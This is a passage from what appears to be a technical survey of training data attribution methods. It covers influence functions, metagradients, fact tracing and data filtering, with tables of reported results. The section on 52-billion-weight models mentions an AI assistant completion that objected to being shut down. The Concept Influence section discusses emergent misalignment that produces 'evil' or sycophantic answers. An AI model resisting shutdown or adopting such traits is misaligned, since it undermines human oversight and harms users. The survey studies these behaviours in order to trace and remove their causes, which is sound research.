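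*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that randomness should be part of the definition of influence rather than averaged away. Because training is random, a dataset produces a distribution of possible models. The paper defines an example's influence as the difference between that distribution and the one produced without the example. This difference can be a change in the mean or variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other.

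The three-example model shows why the definition matters. Suppose the order of the examples in its single pass is random. The final weight is 2.375 if C comes last, 1.625 if it comes second and 1.25 if it comes first, so the average is 1.75. Without A, the weight is 2.25 or 1.5, so the average is 1.875. Removing A therefore raises the weight by 0.125 on average, although it lowered the weight by 0.125 in the run we followed. Without C, the weight is always 0.75, so removing C lowers the average by 1 and eliminates the variation between runs.

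Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one point changed the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, so a score based on averages would have ranked it lower. Under the distributional view, one could trace an error by estimating how leaving out a page changes the share of retrained models that make it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation approaches influence functions as training gets longer, even when the loss has many minima. This may explain why influence functions work as well as they do in deep networks.

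### MAGIC: the exact gradient of one run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead traces one particular training run and removes the noise by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. The final model then depends only on the training data, so at least in principle a method could perfectly predict the effect of changing that data.

MAGIC gives each example's loss a multiplier, normally 1, and computes the gradient of an output with respect to all the multipliers. A gradient with respect to a choice made before training is called a metagradient. The algorithm, REPLAY, runs backpropagation through the whole training process:

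1. It computes how the output responds to the final weights and the optimiser's stored averages.
2. It loads the state and the batch from the last step and calculates how each example in that batch affected the output through that step.
3. It works out how the output responds to the state before that step.
4. It repeats the previous two steps back to the start of training and adds up each example's contributions.

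Storing every state would take too much space, so REPLAY stores a few and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it needs about T log T extra steps but holds only about log T states at once. It follows the same unrolled formula as SOURCE, but uses the real Hessians at every step and the training run's own optimiser. One backward run yields a score for every training example.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining with the same seed and order. For a ResNet-9 trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the other methods' predictions before plotting them.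 The comparison slightly favors MAGIC because the other methods estimate an average over runs and the test used one fixed run, but that alone would hardly explain so large a gap.

The metagradient is exact, but the prediction made from it is still linear. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change to an example's multiplier changes the metagradient only a little. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start tracing from there, but this leaves out the effect of the earliest data.

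Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 minutes on one A100 processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their compute barely rises with the number of outputs, while MAGIC has to repeat its whole calculation for each one. Explaining 500 wrong answers with MAGIC would therefore take at least 1,500 times the compute of training the model.

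*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by combining outputs. Differentiation is linear, so a backward run that starts from a weighted sum of output gradients returns the same weighted sum of the outputs' scores. The paper's method, SPELL, selects a series of such combinations and reconstructs each output's scores from the results, using one forward pass per run. The table shows the LDS for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data.

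| Backward runs | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Language model fine-tuned on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| 50, with SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, with SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, one for each output | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL saves 90% of the compute but loses more than half of the accuracy. It could be useful for a rough survey of many errors, but the exact calculation makes more sense for a single serious error.

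### The optimiser and the learning rate

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of methods that follow the training run into three kinds. First, the formula may not match the training procedure, for example if it was derived for plain gradient descent but the optimiser was AdamW. Second, the formula may approximate a curved response with a straight line. Third, the hardware adds small errors through rounding and the varying order of its operations, which would also affect retraining.

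As we did with A, Deng and colleagues left an example out of one update, replayed the rest of the run unchanged, and recorded how the loss on held-out data changed. Most earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, and they found that accounting for the optimizer actually used removed a large part of the error.

The correction, AdamW-influence, tracks how a change affects the weights and AdamW's running averages of the gradients and their squares, so it accounts for the adaptive step sizes. It takes about three times the memory and compute of the version for plain gradient descent. The program saves space by tracking a random subset of the weights rather than using random projection, which would mix up the weights' separate step sizes.

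The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates that Deng and colleagues report for each model.

| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
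| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for the two small networks. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which move the weights further from the point where the linear estimate holds. Estimation errors also build up over later training steps, so estimates were nearly perfect for examples used close to the end of training and worse for earlier ones. A network's mistake should therefore be easier to trace if it comes from the last stage of fine-tuning than if it comes from early pretraining.

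None of these runs lasted more than about a hundred updates, and the Llama model was fine-tuned on only 512 examples. Since the correlation can be as low as 0.090 after so few updates, we can't assume the estimates would be accurate over a full pretraining run.

### A test on models learning arithmetic

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on a much longer training run. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, including some problems that required multiplying and then adding. The test problems required adding first and then multiplying. The larger model, with 152 million weights, learned to solve all 200 test problems.

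Tracing a full run of the smaller model, with 86 million weights, failed. As the algorithm worked backward, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is more than single-precision arithmetic can represent, and 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the metagradient at each step made every score finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, and neither was distinguishable from chance.

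Tracing short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint, traced only the new steps, and checked the scores by removing 1% of the data and retraining from the same checkpoint.

| Model size | Updates traced | Sequences per update | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
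| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The estimates were less accurate over longer stretches, as Deng and colleagues' results would suggest. They were sometimes less accurate with smaller batches too, but Lee and colleagues usually changed the batch size and the number of updates together, so the effect of each is unclear. For comparison, they scored the same data by the dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, which gave an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21. Those scores hardly predicted the effect of removing data, even though they looked plausible, with arithmetic near the top as helpful and web text near the bottom as harmful.

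The failure over the full run is compatible with the near-perfect results that Ilyas and Engstrom reported, because they used smooth training recipes and their language models started from pretrained weights. Lee and colleagues also tried to smooth their training by increasing a damping term in the optimiser. At the stronger settings, the smaller model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 under the ordinary recipe. How accurately anyone can trace a model's behaviour thus depends partly on how its developers trained it, and a model trained with the recipe that is easiest to trace may not learn the skill in question.

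Even accurate scores applied only to the training run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text correlated at most 0.09 with the old one. The pattern across types of data was much more stable. Worked examples and single-step arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and web text was underrepresented while the model was learning the skill.

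Lee and colleagues also deleted each type of data and retrained, because a type that is overrepresented at both extremes could help or hurt overall. Without the worked examples, the larger model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same number of blocks at random. The worked examples were the only data in the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them to learn the format as much as the arithmetic.

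## What do these methods find in large language models?

No one can yet trace a full pretraining run exactly, so studies of large language models use scores that take less computation, mostly influence functions or compressed gradients from the finished model. These scores identify relevant training text, but much of it is related to the answer without stating it. Each document usually contributes very little, and documents that do state a fact can rank surprisingly low.

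### Influence functions at 52 billion weights

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a team at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied influence functions to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights, the first use of the method on language models at this scale. For each prompt and completion, the team estimated how much the completion's log-probability would change if another copy of a 512-token training sequence were added to the training data.

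The slowest part is computing a gradient for every training sequence. Shortlisting the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the prompt saves time, but it misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. So the team also computed gradients for an unfiltered sample and compared each one with dozens of prompts at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences this way, still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

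A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored above 1 for the eight prompts plotted. Most completions must therefore have come from many sequences together, though some sequences contributed far more than others. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt.

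The kind of training text ranked highest changed with the size of the model. In one completion, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 sequences mostly shared short strings of words with that completion. One was a news article about a government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both shared the completion's theme of wanting to survive, but few of its words.

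These lists probably look a little more sensible than the raw scores because the team filtered them. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, so the team marked them as spurious and usually showed the top sequences from the rest. They didn't know whether the spurious sequences reflected an error in the method or a real effect. The scores approximate the PBRF, which describes a small adjustment to the finished model, so they don't predict what retraining would do.

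A training sequence had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the completion. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a sentence that starts with "George Washington" and ends with his office would have almost no influence. When someone is searching for the source of a false statement, a page that makes that statement can therefore get a score near zero.

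### Facts and reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare answers to factual questions with answers to simple mathematical ones. They studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, half of them wrongly, and 40 mathematical questions, which asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of a linear equation. Ranking every pretraining document for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

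Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample did contain documents with one of the intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked below the top 500.

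The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that was influential for one slope question was usually influential for others too, whereas most factual questions shared few influential documents. To check whether similar wording explained this correlation, Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

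The models may instead have relied on rare documents for reasoning, which a sample of 2.5 billion tokens could easily miss. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and they are probably right, because the documents they found were clearly relevant. But the rankings are noisy. For the mathematical question whose influence was most concentrated, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

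A model's wrong date may come from a page that states it, but a wrong sum probably doesn't. Even for factual questions, about half of the smaller model's lists of influential documents and most of the larger model's lists had no document that stated the answer.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

If the aim is to find documents that state a fact, an ordinary search engine often does better than gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, showed this with TrackStar, a method efficient enough to cover a whole pretraining set. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, and scored every passage in four steps:

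1. TrackStar computes the passage's gradient and divides each entry by the typical size of that weight's gradients, which the optimiser has already estimated. This stops a few weights with unusually large gradients from dominating.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. It scales down directions that many gradients share. These include directions common to the test questions, which would otherwise favour passages that resemble the question template.
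4. It scales the result to length 1, so that passages with large gradients don't appear at the top of every list.

A passage's score is the dot product of its compressed gradient and the question's gradient, processed the same way. The program processes each passage once and can reuse the result for any question. At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients would take about 48 terabytes.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. They checked whether the top passages stated the fact and whether they influenced the model. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar was better at finding influential passages than BM25, a standard word-matching formula from 1994, but worse at finding passages that stated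 the fact.

BM25 does well because facts usually involve rare names. It adds up a weight for each query word that appears in a document, with adjustments for repetition and length. In a common version, the weight is:

log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1)

Here C is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in ten of them has a weight of 11.5, while a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A search for Carleton College therefore returns mostly pages that mention Carleton. A gradient doesn't single out rare words in this way, because it also reflects the format of the question, the type of answer and everything else that affects the prediction.

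But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same passages even for a model that wasn't trained on them. Chang and colleagues found that many influential passages supported the answer without stating the fact, for example by making a certain name or type of answer more likely. A model might place Carleton in the United States largely because its training data describes hundreds of other American colleges. Those same passages could also lead it to give the wrong country for a college elsewhere, even though all of them are true.

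The two targets moved closer together as models grew and trained on more text. The test of influence is also biased because it measures the effect of training on a passage once more. A passage that the model has already memorized would barely change it, even if the model first learned the fact from that passage.

The size of the search also affects the results. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 at finding a correct sentence when each question came with only 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so 1 is perfect. Results from small pools of candidates are weak evidence of how well a method would search a real pretraining set.

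OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, searches trillions of training tokens for text that overlaps with a model's output, without using gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, point out that such methods rely on the assumption that shared wording is informative about the model's behaviour. For the shop's chatbot, this would often be good enough. A search for "14 days" and "return" would find all twenty copies of the outdated page, which is what someone cleaning the data needs, but it would not show whether the chatbot's answer depended on them.

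### Removing a pattern and retraining

None of the results so far establishes that the pretraining documents identified as influential are the ones the model learned from, and there is reason to doubt it. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in the weights need not change a model's behaviour.

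Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the question by controlling what the model could learn from:

1. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. For grammar, they used an automatic parser. For facts, they removed sentences that mentioned both parts, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned just one of them if it was not too common.
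2. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text, starting from the same initial weights.
3. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these, the removed sentences had evidently made the difference.
4. They scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

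The team used small GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They tested K-FAC (a simpler form of EK-FAC), TrackStar and a plain comparison of gradients. They ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version, for example "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting one influence from the other cancels whatever the two versions have in common.

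The table gives results for the models trained on the most text. The middle column is the highest share of the top ten that any of the three methods recovered from the removed set.

| What the team removed | Best of the three methods | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (but not "There are all cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
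| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. The plain comparison of gradients was consistently the weakest. BM25 scored low on facts, but this doesn't contradict Chang and colleagues, because subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the word "Paris" and leaves BM25 only "France" to match. Its scores improved substantially when the team ranked sentences by the correct version alone.

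The gradient methods did about as well without the subtraction on facts and two of the patterns, but the subtraction was essential for reflexives and for words like "anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues note that such pairs are usually unavailable outside a test. But someone investigating a known error often has one. The shop knows that its chatbot said 14 and should have said 30, so it could look for documents that favour 14 over 30.

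Most of the other influential sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues, who removed such indirect influential sentences. Accuracy fell further than when they removed the same number of random sentences, so at least some of the indirect evidence did help the model.

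The results for facts are less clear. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes the fragments to scaling each gradient to length 1, as TrackStar does. This scaling gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text. Some of the text ranked as influential is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

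Facts were also hard to remove. The full Wikipedia model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia mentioned often enough to test. The filtered model failed on only 261 of those and still got about 400 right, even though the filter was meant to remove the sentences that taught them. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their filter misses some names, and a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice test. Filtering sometimes improved the answers, as when removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The researchers also trained only one model per setting, so retraining noise may account for some of the differences.

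### Why repeated facts are hard to trace

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided leaks of this kind by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on made-up functions that always return the same value and on made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. The model could have learned these only from the fine-tuning documents. They varied the number of differently worded documents teaching each fact from 1 to 50.

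Recall is the share of a fact's N documents that appeared in the top N of the ranking. With 50 invented functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Most other gradient methods had low recall throughout. Adding documents that copied the form of the test question but described other functions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 did well in all of these tests because each function had a unique name.

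The main reason lies in the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, also called cross-entropy. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). Differentiating each with respect to the weights gives:

∇(−log p) = −∇p/p

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p/p − ∇p/(1 − p) = −∇p/(p(1 − p))

The cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. At the model's output, the log-odds gradient stays at a moderate size however confident the model is. (Measured on the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, its length is always between 1 and about 1.4.) The cross-entropy gradient therefore shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, so once a model has learned a fact thoroughly, the tokens that state it produce almost no cross-entropy gradient.

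This is useful during training, which should focus on what the model still gets wrong, but it makes tracing harder. Suppose a document has 200 tokens. The model predicts the token that states the fact with a probability of 0.999, so that token's factor is 0.001. It predicts each of the other 199 with a probability of 0.5, so each has a factor of 0.5. Those factors add up to 99.5, about 100,000 times the factor of the token that states the fact. The document's average gradient therefore mostly reflects wording and punctuation.

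Repetition makes this worse because the fact repeats while the wording differs from document to document, so the model becomes confident about the fact but not about the rest. Similarly, by the end of training, the chatbot assigns such a high probability to "14" that none of the twenty copies of the shop's outdated page produces much of a gradient at that word.

Yu and colleagues computed the gradients from the log-odds, which removes the factor (1 − p), and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the example, the first change raises the important token's share from one in 100,000 to one in 200, and the second discards most of the other tokens. The table shows the recall of a plain gradient dot product with 50 documents per invented function and added distractors.

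| Tokens included in the score | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 in each document | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the plain dot product. One document that taught a sorting rule moved from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. Changing the loss shifted its highest-scoring tokens from the names of objects to mostly the words that gave the outcome.

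The experiment probably overstates the effect of repetition alone. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model was trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only 4 times when each fact had 50. A document could be harder to trace simply because the model was trained on it fewer times. This doesn't undermine the fix, which they tested on the same trained models.

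It is also debatable whether every document that states a fact should rank highly. If 50 documents teach the same fact, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, so a low score may be correct. Recall instead measures whether a method can find all 50, which an engineer needs in order to delete a false claim.

A test on an existing benchmark suggests that the better rankings also reflect how much the model depends on the documents. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they removed the most documents, changing the loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Averaging only the top tokens made little difference in this test, so changing the loss is more dependable. Neither change has been tested on answers longer than one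 token, and the best number of tokens to keep varied between tasks.

### How far the methods agree

Different methods mostly don't produce similar rankings. Agreement would have been reassuring, since no method is clearly correct. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven open models on each of five datasets and compared 12 methods on 1,000 random documents per model. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) from a separate model, and shared words.

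Rank correlations between different kinds of method were low, and those between gradients and embeddings were negligible. Plain gradients and gradients corrected with an approximate Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average, even though both are supposed to estimate influence. The pattern barely changed across models.

Schoenegger and Roth also ran a more forgiving test. They picked random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 0.65 only for word matching paired with embeddings. They conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of documents while disagreeing about the ranking as a whole.

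A less comforting explanation is that the test counts exactly opposite rankings of documents as perfect agreement, because it fits a separate weight for each query and that weight can be negative. An accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's, which counts pairs in the same order) of roughly 0.5 or −0.5. So if accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably agree on some queries and reverse each other on others. For tracing errors, a reversal would mean confusing the documents that caused a wrong answer with those that discouraged it.

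Looking at individual lists showed some reasons for the disagreement. BM25 often matched stock phrases that recurred throughout the fine-tuning data, such as instructions to adopt a persona. Gradients and some other methods grouped examples by the kind of response, and sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff. Both groupings reflect something real about the data, but they would send an engineer to different documents. (Concept Influence, which traces a chosen concept instead of the loss on particular words, is one attempt to make the target more specific.)

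### Tracing through several training stages

Assistants go through several stages of training, but most of these studies trace only one. Ruis and colleagues took answers from fine-tuned models but computed the document gradients on the models before fine-tuning. They ignored the fine-tuning data and assumed that fine-tuning left the effect of each pretraining document unchanged.

Suppose that in the three-example model, A and B are pretraining data and C, the mislabelled example, is fine-tuning data. If we assumed that fine-tuning changes nothing, we would estimate A's effect on the final weight as 0.25, twice the true value of 0.125. Searching only the pretraining data would also miss C, which caused the error.

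Ruis and colleagues justify leaving out fine-tuning by arguing that it mostly enhances abilities the model already has. That is reasonable for simple arithmetic, but less so for an assistant's manner, its refusals or its knowledge of a company's policies, which developers often add during fine-tuning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* notes that its scores concern how a response became part of the model's repertoire before fine-tuning, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another. Some of the responses also came from an assistant larger than any of the four models the team analysed.

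SOURCE can follow an example's effect through later stages of training, but its published tests used far smaller models. Effects are even harder to trace through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data. For example, when an OpenAI model began to overuse the word "goblin", a search of the pretraining data would probably have led to fantasy stories. Those could explain how the model learned the word, but not why it had begun to use it so often.

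## Does changing the traced data correct the error?

To test a trace in practice, researchers change the data it identifies, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away. Deleting any data changes a model somewhat, so they also delete the same number of examples at random for comparison. They also check whether a method that needs less compute, such as a classifier or a language model that reads the data, would have chosen better examples. Tracing passes this test in some narrow fine-tuning experiments, but the improvement is often small, and sometimes reading the data works better. The result also depends heavily on whether researchers delete the traced examples or rewrite them.

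### Finding wrong labels

The oldest use of attribution for repair is to find wrong labels, usually by ranking training examples by self-influence, the effect of each example on its own loss. Pruthi and colleagues explain that a mislabelled example is an outlier, and that training on it lowers the loss on its own wrong label. According to *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), the model has to memorise that label because it can't infer it from similar examples. A person then checks the labels, starting with the examples that have the highest self-influence.

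Ranking examples by loss would be simpler than ranking them by self-influence, but the one-weight model shows how the two rankings can differ. The gradient of its loss is (wx − y)x, so the squared gradient is 2x² times the loss. Ranking by squared gradient gives the same order as ranking by self-influence here. Suppose the correct label is always x. Two training examples have x = 1 and the correct label 1, and a third has x = 3 but is mislabelled 9. Training to convergence gives a weight of about 2.64.

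| Example | Loss | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct example (x = 1, y = 1) | 1.34 | 2.68 |
| Mislabelled example (x = 3, y = 9) | 0.60 | 10.71 |

Ranking by loss would put the two correct examples first for checking, because the wrong label has shifted the weight so far that the model now fits the mislabelled example better than the others. Self-influence ranks the mislabelled example first because it also reflects how strongly each example affects the weight.

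Real data gives some support for this. *Influence Sketching* (2016) scored the software files used to train a malware detector, and the influence scores separated files with doubtful labels from the rest better than the model's prediction errors did. In *Traceprop*'s test, the size of the gradient also worked better than the loss, but more elaborate scores gave no further improvement. The choice of attribution method also matters. On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, *f-INE* and TracIn performed almost equally well, while *f-INE* found on average 3.83% more of the wrong labels than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK.

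Self-influence can miss a wrong label once a network has memorised it, because the gradient for that example may then be close to zero. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that a mislabelled example can have a smaller gradient than a correct one. It proposes instead training the network further on the suspect examples and measuring how much their losses change. The losses of correctly labelled examples should change less, because similar training examples already support their labels.

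A search for wrong labels can also start from the model's mistakes. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) averages each training example's influence over all the test images that the model misclassified. For both handwritten digits and chest X-rays, examples with deliberately flipped labels tended to score as contributing to the mistakes, while most correctly labelled digits scored as reducing them. Finding the flipped labels doesn't show how much the model depended on them, so it is an easier test than repairing the model.

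### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Many faults in language models are not caused by a single wrong label. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to find the training examples responsible and argued that the usual influence score is poorly suited to finding them.

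That score is computed from the loss on a test answer, which is the sum of the losses on all its tokens. Most of those tokens reflect the answer's topic and phrasing rather than the trait being investigated. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The training text that influence functions linked to this answer was mostly about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

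Concept Influence measures a trait directly, as a direction v in the activations of one layer. One way to find such a direction is to average the activations for responses that show the trait and subtract the average for responses that don't. The strength of the trait in a test answer is then the dot product v·a(test), where a(test) is the layer's activation for that answer. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity where the gradient of the answer's loss used to be:

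score = −∇(v·a(test))·H⁻¹∇ℓ(example)

A positive score means training on the example should strengthen the trait. For the question about revenge, the highest-ranked text was now about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Kowal and colleagues note that the top group of examples scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under influence functions. This ratio means little because one score measures a change in an activation and the other measures a change in a loss.

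To test the rankings from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. The researchers removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the models, and had a language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic their answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits.

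Training on only the top 10–20% of examples often produced a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 to about 10. Some of that increase would have happened without a good ranking, because half of the full dataset was harmless and diluted the rest. A small set of examples can also be enough to produce a trait without being necessary for it. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) found that networks still learned a concept no matter which small subset of the examples that taught it was removed.

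### Faster approximations

Concept Influence takes as long as ordinary influence functions, but Kowal and colleagues derive two much faster approximations from it. They first drop the inverse Hessian. Then they ignore how the weights connect the training example to the test answer, which leaves a simple question: would the change in activations that lowers the loss on the training example point along v? Projection Difference estimates this as:

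v·(a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here y is the training response to the prompt x, and y′ is the model's own response. If the two responses are similar, the difference is small, as it should be, because training on that example would change the model little. Vector Filter leaves out y′ and uses only v·a(x, y).

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1× |
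| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1× |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2× |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4× |

The times for the first two methods don't include preparing the inverse Hessian. The faster methods also need only the original model, so a developer can screen data before fine-tuning on it.

Ignoring the connections between weights works only when the training data resembles the behaviour under investigation. Both approximations, Vector Filter and Projection Difference, did well at tracing "evil" answers to misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. On the mathematical mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. This makes sense because wrong sums don't read as malicious, even if training on many of them makes a model behave maliciously.

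Vector Filter did best on a more realistic dataset, OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for instruction-following, and its "evil" score was 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, but most of the data was evidently unnecessary for learning to follow instructions.

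### Classifiers and language-model judges

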